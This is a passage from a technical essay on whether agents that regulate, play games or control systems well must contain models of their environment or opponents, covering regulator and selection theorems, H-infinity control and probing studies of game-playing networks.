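The king-and-jack game illustrates the last condition. Suppose the caller sees some evidence about the bettor's card, writes a note, and then forgets everything else. Somebody then offers the caller a ticket that pays $1 if the card is a king. If the price is always 60 cents, the note only has to record "buy" or "don't buy". But if the price could be anything from $0 to $1, the caller needs different notes for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, because it should buy a 65-cent ticket at 0.7 but not at 0.6. The same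 argument applies to any two probabilities, so the shortest adequate note is equivalent to the probability of a king.

This is a much better argument for an internal model, and the model it requires is a belief about hidden information. But that belief depends on the bettor's strategy, which Wentworth's regulator in effect has from the start. Unlike a minimax player, the regulator is choosing a best response to a known distribution.

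New cards dealt during a poker hand change which holdings are strong, so DeepStack must store enough information to handle many possible situations. It can do this without storing probabilities for the opponent's cards, because it aims for a guaranteed minimum payoff rather than the highest expected payoff against a particular opponent.

Even a player who wants the highest payoff may not need to represent the opponent. The post *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that modeling how one's choices affect the payoff is enough, and that reinforcement learning without a model of the environment is therefore consistent with the regulator theorems. Exp3 is a simple example of such learning. Later selection theorems, including those in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), are attempts to derive internal structure from good performance across many tasks, usually measured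 by regret.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) instead ask whether an outside observer can consistently interpret a regulator as having beliefs. Their agent has an internal state x, which determines its next action and changes with each observation, and its environment has a state y. The observer chooses a *good set* of pairs (x, y) to represent the agent's goal. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, a non-empty subset of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once in it.

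When the agent is in state x, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with x:

ψ(x) = all y for which (x, y) is in the regulating set

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently. After each action and observation, the new belief includes every state that the old belief leaves possible. It may also include others, because the agent is allowed to forget. The beliefs also always imply that the agent is meeting its goal. The converse holds too, so an agent regulates successfully exactly when an observer can interpret it this way.

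A counter game shows what beliefs a minimax player might have. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of 12, and whoever takes the last counter wins. After each game, they start a new pile of 12 with the same player going first. The second player can always win by taking two counters when the opponent takes one, and one when the opponent takes two, so each pair of moves removes three. That player only has to remember how many counters to take next and doesn't need to count the pile.

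Let the environment's state be the number of counters left and the opponent's plan for all its future moves. An observer can choose a regulating set that includes every possible plan. When the player is about to take two counters, the observer then attributes to it the belief that 2, 5, 8 or 11 counters are left and that the opponent might do anything, so the player has no belief about the opponent's habits.

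The observer could also choose a smaller regulating set, made up of the states in which the opponent's plan is always to take one counter and there are 2, 5, 8 or 11 counters. On this interpretation, the same player is certain that the opponent always takes one. The player hasn't changed, so the theorem permits an observer to attribute a policy model to it but doesn't require one.

Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence, and stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. They also note that the attributed model may be trivial. A doorstop succeeds at holding a door open, so under the theorem it can be attributed a belief, but that belief never changes, whereas a detective's attributed beliefs change with every clue. The theorem covers only deterministic systems, so it doesn't apply to an Even who tosses a coin. The nearest equivalent for that player would be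 an unchanging belief, like the doorstop's, that Odd may show either side.

### Known and worst-case disturbances

Control engineers face a similar choice between modelling a disturbance and preparing for the worst one. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes the *internal model principle* as the rigorous result that plays a similar role to Conant and Ashby's claim. The principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, concerns linear systems whose disturbances, such as a constant push or a regular oscillation, come from a known kind of linear process. A controller has to contain a copy of that process to cancel the disturbance completely and to keep doing so if the system differs slightly from its specification.

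Suppose a heating system has an error x that would halve at each step on its own, but a constant draught adds 1 each time. With a control input u, the next error is 0.5x + u + 1. A controller that uses u = −0.5x leaves a permanent error of 1. If the controller also keeps a running total m of past errors and uses u = −0.5x − 0.5m, the total settles at 2 and the error falls to zero. The total then stays constant, as the draught does, so it is the required copy. The designer has to know that the draught is constant, but the controller finds its size from the errors. This is like having a policy model of an opponent whose pattern is known in advance.

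*H-infinity control* makes no assumption about the pattern. The next state is Ax + Bu + w, where the matrices A and B describe the system and w is a disturbance that can take any value. The controller tries to minimise, and the disturbance to maximise, the total over time of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²‖w‖²

The matrices Q and R set the cost of errors and of control effort. The last term charges the disturbance for its size, so that it cannot win merely by being enormous. This is a zero-sum game. When the controller can see the whole state, Renganathan, Iannelli and Rantzer (2023), in *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control*, give its solution as

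- control: u = −Kx, with K = R⁻¹BᵀMΛ⁻¹A
- worst-case disturbance: w = Lx, with L = γ⁻²MΛ⁻¹A

where M = Q + AᵀMΛ⁻¹A and Λ = I + (BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²I)M. The solution requires M to be smaller than γ²I, where I is the identity matrix.

For a system with a single variable, let A, B and R be 1, Q be 1.2 and γ² be 4. Then M = 2, Λ = 2.5, K = 0.8 and L = 0.2. The controller removes 80 percent of the error at each step, while the worst-case disturbance adds 20 percent of it. If there were no disturbance, the best controller would remove only about 65 percent. If the system starts with no error, the total penalty for errors and control effort is at most four times the total squared disturbance, for any disturbance. The designer uses the worst-case disturbance as a simulated opponent to calculate K, but the finished controller needs only K and the current error.

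A controller often cannot measure the whole state and has to estimate it, much as a poker player has to allow for hidden cards. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover and colleagues, 1989) derives the controller for this case. The controller's estimator predicts the next state as if the worst-case disturbance were acting, even if the actual disturbance is mild. Its estimates therefore depend on a simulated opponent, as do the beliefs in DeepStack's solver.

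The worst-case view treats noise, such as the weather, as an adversary, while the older H2 control assumes random noise with known statistics. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, remarks that the worst-case view would seem misguided if it did not let engineers treat noise and uncertainty about the system in the same way.

Renganathan and colleagues also consider a controller that does not know A and B but has a list of candidate systems that includes the true one. At each step, it picks the candidate that best fits the past and uses the control designed for it. They prove that a disturbance can prevent this controller from ever settling on the true system. The disturbance only has to equal the difference between what a false candidate predicts and what the true system would do without the disturbance, which makes the true system behave exactly like the false candidate.

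They also prove that the controller's regret grows more slowly than time. Regret here measures how much the controller's states and inputs differ from those of an H-infinity controller that knows the true system. A false model can be good enough because, as long as the disturbance makes the true system behave like the false one, the control designed for the false system is the right one to use. Creating this resemblance may also require a large disturbance, which is not necessarily the worst one for the controller.

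## Selection theorems and the choice of regret benchmark

Renganathan and colleagues proved that a controller can meet a worst-case standard while relying on a false model of its system. Selection theorems, which infer an agent's internal structure from its low regret, usually use a different standard. The recent theorems measure regret against the best that any policy could achieve in the agent's actual environment. If that environment contains an opponent, the best policy is a best response to that opponent, which a minimax player doesn't try to find.

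### Adapting to announced changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision in an environment made up of random variables. A *causal model* of this environment specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict what would happen if someone intervened and changed a variable. In the paper's setting, someone intervenes before the agent decides. The agent knows exactly what changed but gets no practice in the changed environment. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the best policy for the changed environment.

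The theorem covers changes to any variable and random mixtures of such changes. If an agent has no regret under any of them, its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its payoff. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. The exceptions require finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average.

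The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. Matching pennies is simple enough to show the idea. Suppose Odd shows heads with probability h, and a referee then turns Odd's coin to tails with probability q. Even knows q but doesn't see the coin. The chance of heads is now (1 − q)h, so Even should switch from heads to tails when

q = 1 − 1/(2h)

Even should switch at q = 1/6 if Odd shows heads six times in ten, and at q = 4/9 if Odd shows heads nine times in ten. Anyone who watches Even choose correctly for every q can calculate h from the value of q at which Even switches, so Even must contain Odd's policy in some form.

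If Even chooses by coin toss regardless of q, its play reveals nothing about h. Against the Odd who shows heads six times in ten, this Even earns 0.2 pennies a round less than the best response when q = 0, and 1 penny less when q = 1. The theorem doesn't apply to this Even, although its strategy is minimax.

Opponents rarely announce how they have changed, but Richens and Everitt argue that adapting to an unannounced change is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not influence the environment, which is a more serious restriction for games. This holds for a single round of matching pennies but not for chess, where each move affects the reply. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to decisions that do influence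 the environment.

### Pursuing many goals

A second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

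Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.6 and δ is 0.1, for example, the error is at most 0.073 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0073 for goals of depth 10,001.

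The proof uses goals that begin with a commitment. A fixed opponent can serve as the environment. Suppose Odd again shows heads six times in ten, and Even has to show heads 100 times. Before starting, Even must commit to getting either at most r matches or more than r. The median number of matches is 60, so Even should commit to "more than r" when r is below 60 and to "at most r" otherwise. By varying r, an observer can find where Even's choice switches and infer that Odd shows heads about 60 percent of the time.

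The model that the observer extracts is a model only in a limited sense. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes the transition probabilities, not that the agent uses them to plan. The theorem would also apply to an enormous table listing choices for every goal.

The requirement to do well on *every* goal is stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals, and still recovered accurate models from the agents whose average regret was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know*, by Aran Nayebi, proves a version of the theorem that requires only low average regret over a suitable set of goals.

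The original theorem covers only deterministic agents, but minimax players often randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, showing that they too must encode their environment if δ is below 1/2. Some such limit is necessary, because an agent that chooses between "at most r" and "more than r" by coin toss, and then does its best, succeeds half the time. That is always at least half of the best possible chance, so the agent achieves δ = 1/2 on these goals without containing any information about Odd.

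An agent that looks only one step ahead does not need an accurate world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal for immediate goals need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, and Nayebi's theorem likewise does not require such a model at a depth of one. Roughly, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. In a round of matching pennies, Even's best response is heads whenever Odd's probability h of showing heads is above 1/2, so Even's choice of heads reveals only that h is above 1/2.

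### Hidden state and memory

So far, the agent has either known what changed or seen the whole state. In most games against an unfamiliar opponent, it has to learn from experience what it is facing, which raises the question of what it must remember.

Nayebi answers this with bets. After some history of observations and actions, the agent bets for or against a future event. Let m be the distance between the event's probability and 1/2, and let w be the probability that the agent makes the wrong bet. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, is

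regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Now take two histories that end with the same observation. After one of them the event has a probability of at least 1/2 + m, and after the other at most 1/2 − m. An agent whose memory is the same after both will bet in the same way after both. Its two probabilities of being wrong add up to 1, so they average 1/2. Over a whole collection of paired histories and bets, it follows that

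average regret ≥ (q/2) × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where q is the probability that a pair and a bet drawn at random conflict in this way and the agent's memory doesn't tell the two histories apart. If every bet is on an event with a chance of 80 percent after one history and 20 percent after the other, m is 0.3 and an agent that confuses every pair has an average regret of at least 0.375. An agent with lower regret must be distinguishing some of them.

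Yamin and colleagues obtain a similar result for actions. Their agent may be in either of two environments that look the same at some shared state, where no action is good in both. Let ε be the most that the agent's total payoff falls short of the best possible in either environment. They prove that

difference between the two memory distributions ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ × γᵗ × g)

The difference is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the agent's memory at the shared state has the same distribution in both environments and 1 if the distributions never overlap. In the formula for η, ρ is the least probability with which a near-optimal agent reaches the shared state at time t, γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a payoff, and g is the least that a wrong action costs there. The time t can differ between the environments, so each has its own η. The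 proof has three steps:

1. A wrong action at the shared state costs at least γᵗ × g, and the agent is there with probability at least ρ. Since its total shortfall is at most ε, it chooses a wrong action there with probability at most η.
2. An action that is right in the first environment is wrong in the second. The agent therefore chooses the first environment's right actions with probability at least 1 − η₁ in the first environment and at most η₂ in the second.
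3. The agent sees the same state and has the same goal in both, so only its memory can produce this difference. The memory distributions must differ by at least as much as the action probabilities do.

Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent must reach either the upper or the lower end, but the up and down controls are swapped in half of the episodes. An agent without memory reached the correct end in 19 percent of episodes, below the 50 percent it could have achieved by always committing to one arm. An agent that could see its last few states and actions succeeded in 88 percent, and two agents with recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, succeeded in 75 and 78 percent. A recurrent agent that was given the correct controls also succeeded in only 78 percent, so the recurrent agents' remaining failures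 may come from training difficulties rather than missing information.

The researchers then tried to predict from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On an agent's first visit to the fork, the prediction was no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor shows whether they are swapped. After the agent tried one arm and came back, the prediction was at least 97 percent accurate for the agents with memory but stayed at 50 percent for the agent without it.

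### Two opponents as two environments

None of these papers applies its theorem to the opponents in a zero-sum game, so the calculation below uses their reasoning but is not one of their results. It treats each fixed opponent as a separate environment, as Bai and colleagues do for opponents whose policy depends only on the current state.

In double-stakes rock-paper-scissors, let one opponent always show rock and another always show scissors. The best responses are again paper, for 1 point a round, and rock, for 2. Suppose a player without memory shows rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. It falls short of the best responses by

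- 1 − p + 2s against always-rock
- 2 − 2r + 2p against always-scissors

Since r + p + s = 1, giving the first shortfall a weight of 4/5 and the second a weight of 1/5 produces

4/5 × (1 − p + 2s) + 1/5 × (2 − 2r + 2p) = 4/5 + 2s

This weighted average is never below 0.8, so at least one of the two shortfalls is 0.8 or more. The player can hold both to 0.8 only by showing paper one time in five and rock four times in five. Changing the probabilities on a fixed schedule doesn't help, because the same calculation applies in every round.

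| Strategy without memory | Shortfall against always-rock | Shortfall against always-scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock 4/5, paper 1/5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always rock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always paper | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Minimax (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A player that does better than 0.8 against both must therefore have different memories of them. The argument of Yamin and colleagues also gives a measure of how different. If the player's shortfall in a given round is e₁ against always-rock, it must show paper with probability at least 1 − e₁. If its shortfall is e₂ against always-scissors, it can show paper with probability at most e₂/4, because paper earns 4 points less than rock there. The two memory distributions before that round therefore differ by at least

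1 − e₁ − e₂/4

If both shortfalls are 0.1, the difference is at least 0.875. Someone who could read the player's memory, and knew how it usually looked against each opponent, could then tell which opponent the player was facing about 94 percent of the time. If both shortfalls are 0.8, the bound is 0, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

The argument has to proceed round by round because the player has seen nothing in the first round, so its memory must be the same against both opponents. In that round alone, it scores at least 0.8 points less than the best response to one of them. Yamin and colleagues count every loss from the first move, and their theorem applies only if the total is less than half of the smallest loss from a wrong action, which here means less than half a point. No player can meet that condition against this pair. ForkWorld has the same difficulty, since no agent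 can know on its first visit which way the controls work.

A player that remembers whether the opponent opened with rock or scissors can play the best response from the second round on, so one bit of memory is enough. An Exp3 player's weights come to favour paper against one opponent and rock against the other, so the two sets of weights also count as different memories.

The minimax player earns 1 point a round less than the best response to one opponent and 2 points less than the best response to the other, however long the match. It does poorly by that benchmark, so the theorems' conclusions don't apply to it. Measured against the value of the game, it has no regret, and it can achieve this without any memory of either opponent.

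### Benchmarks between the value and the best response

Researchers also use benchmarks between these two. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, work with the *empirical Nash value*. This is the most a player could guarantee if the opponent were restricted to the policies it actually used during the match. Suppose the opponent shows rock in half of the rounds and scissors in the other half, in an order the player can't predict. The benchmarks are then:

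| Benchmark | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Value of the game | 0 |
| Empirical Nash value | 0.4 |
| Best fixed strategy in hindsight (always rock) | 1 |
| Best response in each round | 1.5 |

A player without memory can reach any of the first three benchmarks in this match. For example, showing rock with probability 0.6 and paper with probability 0.4 earns exactly 0.4 against both rock and scissors. But a selection theorem requires good performance against a whole family of opponents. The value of the game stays at 0 whatever the opponent does, while the last three benchmarks all equal 1 if the opponent always shows rock and 2 if it always shows scissors. A player that comes close to any one of those three in both matches has to distinguish the two opponents.

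A player with low regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, such as one using Exp3, also has low regret against the game's value v, but the reverse doesn't hold. Tian and colleagues and, in 2022, Liu and colleagues constructed games in which no player can achieve low regret against the best fixed policy in a reasonable number of episodes. In those games, a selection theorem that assumes low regret against this benchmark may not apply to any agent that anyone could train.

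Self-play is an exception. Tian and colleagues point out that designers of self-play algorithms do aim for low regret against the best response, because they control both players and so don't have to plan for an adversary. A program may therefore meet this stronger benchmark against copies of itself during training. Any distinctions this requires are among simulated opponents, and the finished program may not need them.

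The weaker benchmark can also require a player to remember past play. In the repeated game with two hidden states, the uninformed player needs some record of the informed player's past actions, such as the two running totals, to secure the value. The record doesn't have to predict the informed player's next action.

### Different memories are less than a policy model

The one-bit player has no estimate of how often its opponent plays each action. If always-rock were replaced by an opponent that plays paper one time in five and rock otherwise, paper would still be the best response, so the player would not need to detect the change. It needs different memory states for two opponents only when they require different actions.

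Yamin and colleagues prove a further theorem that does extract a model from the agent's memory. It applies if the memory is enough to predict, within a small error, how well each action would do at a set of extra test goals. These goals are chosen so that their values are one-step predictions, such as the probability that a given state comes next. A decoder can then recover those predictions from the memory, with an error of at most twice the sum of the error in the predicted values and the error from using a limited set of test goals.

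In a game, a suitable test goal would be a bet that the opponent will show rock next. A player whose memory correctly values such bets on every action has a policy model. But the theorem assumes that the memory can value these bets, which is close to assuming the conclusion, and a player can win without valuing any of them. In ForkWorld, always guessing the most common outcome at the fork gave the wrong next state 46 percent of the time for one recurrent agent and 48 percent for the other. Decoders trained on the agents' internal activity reduced these errors to 17 and 28 percent. The agents' memory therefore carried some information about the dynamics, but not a complete local model.

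Nayebi shows exactly what is missing. Even perfect answers to simple bets for or against an event can't reveal its probability, because the right bet is the same at 60 percent as at 90. The agent also has to choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, for a range of different chances. With K evenly spaced chances, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

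2 × average regret + 1/(4K²)

With ten chances and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

The algorithm of Liu, Luo and colleagues is a more elaborate case of memory without a policy model. It keeps many tables that each predict future losses from every state, pairs each table with a policy suited to it, and learns from its results which tables to favour. Over K episodes, its total regret against the empirical Nash value grows only as √K. If the opponent sticks to one policy, that benchmark is the best response, so the player's average shortfall from the best response falls towards zero. The player never observes the opponent's actions and doesn't know what they are. The algorithm would take far too long to run in practice, but its regret bound shows that the amount of data is not the obstacle.

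### Winning is a single goal

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes an agent that is competent at many goals, including commitments to "at most r matches", which no ordinary game rewards. A player who wants only to win can ignore every feature of the opponent that doesn't affect the player's own best move. As Nayebi remarks, no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between things when the difference doesn't affect its goals.

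Some games do test the same fact about an opponent at different odds, however. Suppose the ante in the king-and-jack game varies from hand to hand, while the bettor's habits and the $10 bet stay the same. With an ante of a dollars, a caller who wants the best response should call when the probability of a king is below

(a + 5) / (a + 10)

When the bet is $10, the caller breaks even if the share of bets that come from a king is 6/11 for the usual ante of $1, 2/3 for an ante of $5 and 3/4 for an ante of $10. If the bettor bets with every king and half of its jacks, two in three bets come from a king, so the caller should fold when the ante is below $5 and call when it is above. Against a bettor who bluffs with only a third of its jacks, the caller should switch at an ante of $10. A caller who does nearly as well as possible at every ante, against both bettors, must contain the ratio of each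 bettor's king bets to its jack bets, which is part of a policy model. Varying the ante serves the same purpose as Nayebi's lottery tickets.

A minimax caller also has to adjust to the ante, but it can calculate the adjustment from the rules without knowing which bettor it is facing.

### Playing many games

The same reasoning can be applied to games instead of opponents, and then even the benchmark v makes demands on memory. Suppose a player has to secure the value, which is 0, in both ordinary and double-stakes rock-paper-scissors, without being able to tell which one it is playing. If its exploitability is at most e in both games, then:

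- in the ordinary game, r can exceed s by at most e, or always-paper would exploit it
- in the double-stakes game, p can exceed r by at most e/2, or always-scissors would exploit it
- in the double-stakes game, 2s can exceed p by at most e, or always-rock would exploit it

Together these conditions limit s to 2.5e, r to 3.5e and p to 4e. The probabilities add up to 1, so e must be at least 0.1. The best compromise is to show rock with probability 0.35, paper with 0.4 and scissors with 0.25, which an opponent can exploit for a tenth of a point in each game. A player that does better than this in both games must distinguish between them, but it needs no information about its opponent.

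Again, the player may not need a complete description of each game. Tripling every payoff changes the description but not the minimax strategy, so a player can secure the value of either version without knowing which one it is playing. A player that can practise each game may also not need a payoff table, since it can learn from its own results, as Exp3 does. But if it has to play well from the first round in a wide variety of games, it needs enough of each game's description to determine a minimax strategy, and it can't get that information by playing.

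## When trained networks represent other agents

Researchers can record a trained network's internal activity during play and check whether it carries information about the other players, which is more direct than inferring what an agent remembers from how well it performs. They have found such information in several networks, but its importance depends on what it describes, what task the network learned and whether the network uses it.

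### Linear probes and interventions

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and calculates its output from them. A *linear probe* tries to read one fact from the activations. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, the probe calculates

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

For example, to test whether a poker network's activations reveal that the opponent holds a king, a researcher records the activations over many hands and labels each hand with the opponent's real card. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and uses some of the hands to find weights w and a constant b that make the probe's output high for a king and low otherwise. The researcher then tests the probe on the remaining hands. If it does better than chance, the information is *decodable*.

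Information that a probe can decode from a network may have no effect on what the network does. Suppose a recurrent network chooses Even's moves in matching pennies, and one of its activations is a running average of Odd's past choices. A probe could read Odd's habits from that activation. But the part of the network that chooses the move may give the activation a weight of zero and play heads and tails with equal probability against every opponent. An untrained recurrent network also keeps traces of its recent inputs, so a careful study compares its probe with one that reads an untrained network and one that reads the raw inputs.

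Researchers test whether a network uses the information by changing its activations and observing how the output changes. *Activation patching* replaces some activations with those the network produces for a different input. *Steering* adds a fixed list of numbers, often the probe's weights, to the activations so that they resemble what they would be if some other fact were true.

### Cooks and their partners

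The most direct test of when a network comes to represent another agent used Overcooked, a simplified cooperative video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for every soup they serve. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network to play the game from rewards alone. Neither the network's design nor its training explicitly required it to model its partner.

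The partners differed only in speed. Each had one waiting time between actions when preparing ingredients and another when serving soup, and in training these ranged from 1 to 9 steps. The agent always waited 2 steps. It couldn't see its partner's waiting times, but it had an extra action that assigned the partner to one of the two jobs.

The researchers compared this agent with two others. One trained with a single partner, and the other trained with varied partners but could not direct them. They ran each agent with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, 20 times per combination, and trained probes to recover the partner's speed at each job from the agent's average activations up to that point in the game:

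| Training partners | Could direct the partner | How well probes recovered the partner's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Yes | Best |
| One | Yes | Less well |
| Varied | No | Worst |

At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved for all three agents as the game went on. To represent its partners well, an agent therefore needed to be able to use information about them, in addition to meeting varied partners.

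The agent's behaviour fits this. It had trained with varied partners and could direct them, and with unfamiliar partners it served more soup than the single-partner agent or a network without memory. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one who had the opposite strengths, soup production recovered and the agent moved the new partner to the other job. Another agent, which could perceive only its own square and what it was holding, still served an average of 9.43 soups per game with new partners of varying competence, compared with 5.8 for a single-partner agent and 1.08 for one without memory.

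Speed at a job is a kind of skill, so this is a mental-state model, though a very limited one with no goals or beliefs. The evidence that the agent uses it is indirect, because Mon-Williams and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. An agent that assigns jobs by speed also has activations that reflect its choice of job, so the probe may partly be detecting that choice. Probes also recovered some information about partners' speeds from the single-partner agent, which had no reason to learn to tell partners apart. The differences between the three agents are therefore better evidence than the accuracy of any one probe.

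### From cooperation to competition

In Overcooked, the best action depends on the partner. A partner who serves quickly should serve, so no fixed division of labour suits everybody. A minimax player in a zero-sum game doesn't need to adjust to its opponent like this. It is more like an agent in the appendix of Mon-Williams and colleagues' paper, which settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities when they made it faster than their chosen speed.

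The study therefore supports the claim that training produces a model of another agent when knowing about that agent changes what the learner should do. This agrees with the memory theorem of Yamin and colleagues and suggests that a network trained to beat many kinds of weak opponents will represent their habits. The study gives no reason to expect the same of a network whose training leads it towards a minimax strategy.

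Self-play is harder to classify than either case. Copies of a network make mistakes during training, and exploiting those mistakes earns rewards. But if every copy makes the same mistake, training can build the response into the network's weights, and the network doesn't need to identify its opponent during a match. Training against many past copies is closer to the Overcooked setting because the copies differ. Competition may also make opponents harder to model, since a poker player can bluff or change style, while the cooks worked at fixed speeds that they had no reason to hide.

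### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) also examines the internals of a policy network, that of Leela Chess Zero, which proposes moves without search. The paper uses about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In the best line of play, the player makes moves 1 and 3, and move 2 is the opponent's reply.

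The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Replacing the activations for the square where move 3 would land with those from a slightly altered position made the network less likely to choose the correct *first* move, with an average effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. A probe identified move 3's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in a copy of the network with random weights. So the network represents its own later move and uses that information to choose the present one.

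The evidence about the opponent's reply is weaker. Patching the square of move 2 had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make move 1 look worse. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer lines, up to move 7. Probes recovered the opponent's replies at moves 2 and 4 with high accuracy, but patching again showed no significant direct role for them. The network contains information about the replies and may use it indirectly, in a way that patching doesn't detect.

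These replies belong to a simulated opponent, because they are the best moves available rather than the moves of any particular player. The version of the network used in both studies receives only the current position, not earlier moves or games, so it cannot store a policy model of the person it is playing.

Even information that affects a network's calculations may not decide its output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first at a middle layer but not in its final output. The later moves of the winning line were still decodable, and patching them changed the odds of the correct move, but the last layers shifted towards safer play and away from sacrifices. When the researchers steered the network against this shift, it recovered the correct move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

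### Predicting games and winning them

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model to predict the next character in records of real chess games. The model learned to represent the board and to estimate the players' skill. Adding a "skill vector" to its activations multiplied its win rate by up to 2.6, so the estimate affects its moves.

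This estimate of a player's skill is a mental-state model with good causal evidence behind it, since steering the estimate upwards makes the network imitate a better player. However, it helps the network predict moves rather than win. Strong and weak players make different moves, so a network trained to predict the next move does better if it represents the skill of the player it is imitating. The ability to play like a beginner would not help a network trained only to win.

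Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, did similar work on poker, training a small language model on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand with about 80 percent accuracy, and a slightly more complex probe reached 98 percent. When the other players' cards were absent from the input, a probe's estimates of the hand's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with simulated values. That chance depends on what the others might hold, so the estimate is related to a belief about hidden information, but it is a single average rather than a distribution over an opponent's cards. The simulated players had randomly chosen styles, so a model of their policies would have been useful for prediction, but the researchers did not probe for one.

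*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) describes a population of agents that learned Capture the Flag, a team game in the video game *Quake III*, from screen images and points alone. The agents won more often than strong human players, and analysis of their activations showed that they encoded high-level knowledge of the game. This knowledge could help an agent work out the state of play, but it is not evidence that the agent distinguished one opponent's habits from another's.

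### Hidden cards in rummy

No published study appears to have probed a poker or Stratego agent trained purely by self-play for a model of its opponent. Ataraxos has a belief network, but its designers trained that network specifically to predict hidden pieces.

The most closely related recent study is *IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026), on Indian rummy, a two-player zero-sum card game in which players draw and discard until one can arrange all 13 cards into valid groups. Mohan trained a network first to imitate a strong rule-based program and then by having it play against two weaker ones. A linear probe of the network ranked cards by how likely the opponent was to hold them. The top 13 included 47.2 percent of the opponent's actual hand, compared with 37.3 percent for a method that treated all unseen cards as equally likely.

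Mohan concludes that the network implicitly models the opponent's hand, which would make this a hidden-information belief, but the comparison with card counting is too weak a test to show this. In rummy, a card that the opponent takes from the face-up pile and keeps is certainly in the opponent's hand. The network receives a list of these cards as input, while the card-counting method gives them no extra weight. The probe could therefore outperform card counting just by reading the list. Without a probe of the raw inputs, we can't tell how much the network has inferred, and without an intervention, we can't tell whether it uses any of this information.

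### Predicting an opponent and adapting to it

A player can predict its opponent accurately and still fail to respond. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, give the two abilities separate names:

- *Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour. The measure is the difference between the predicted actions and the real ones.
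- *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt to that behaviour. The measure is regret against the best response to the actual partner or opponent.

They tested both in rock-paper-scissors, against opponents who made the same choice in all 100 rounds. They prompted language models separately for predictions and for moves, and also ran a simple program that learned from counts and payoffs. The regret per round, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, was:

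| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

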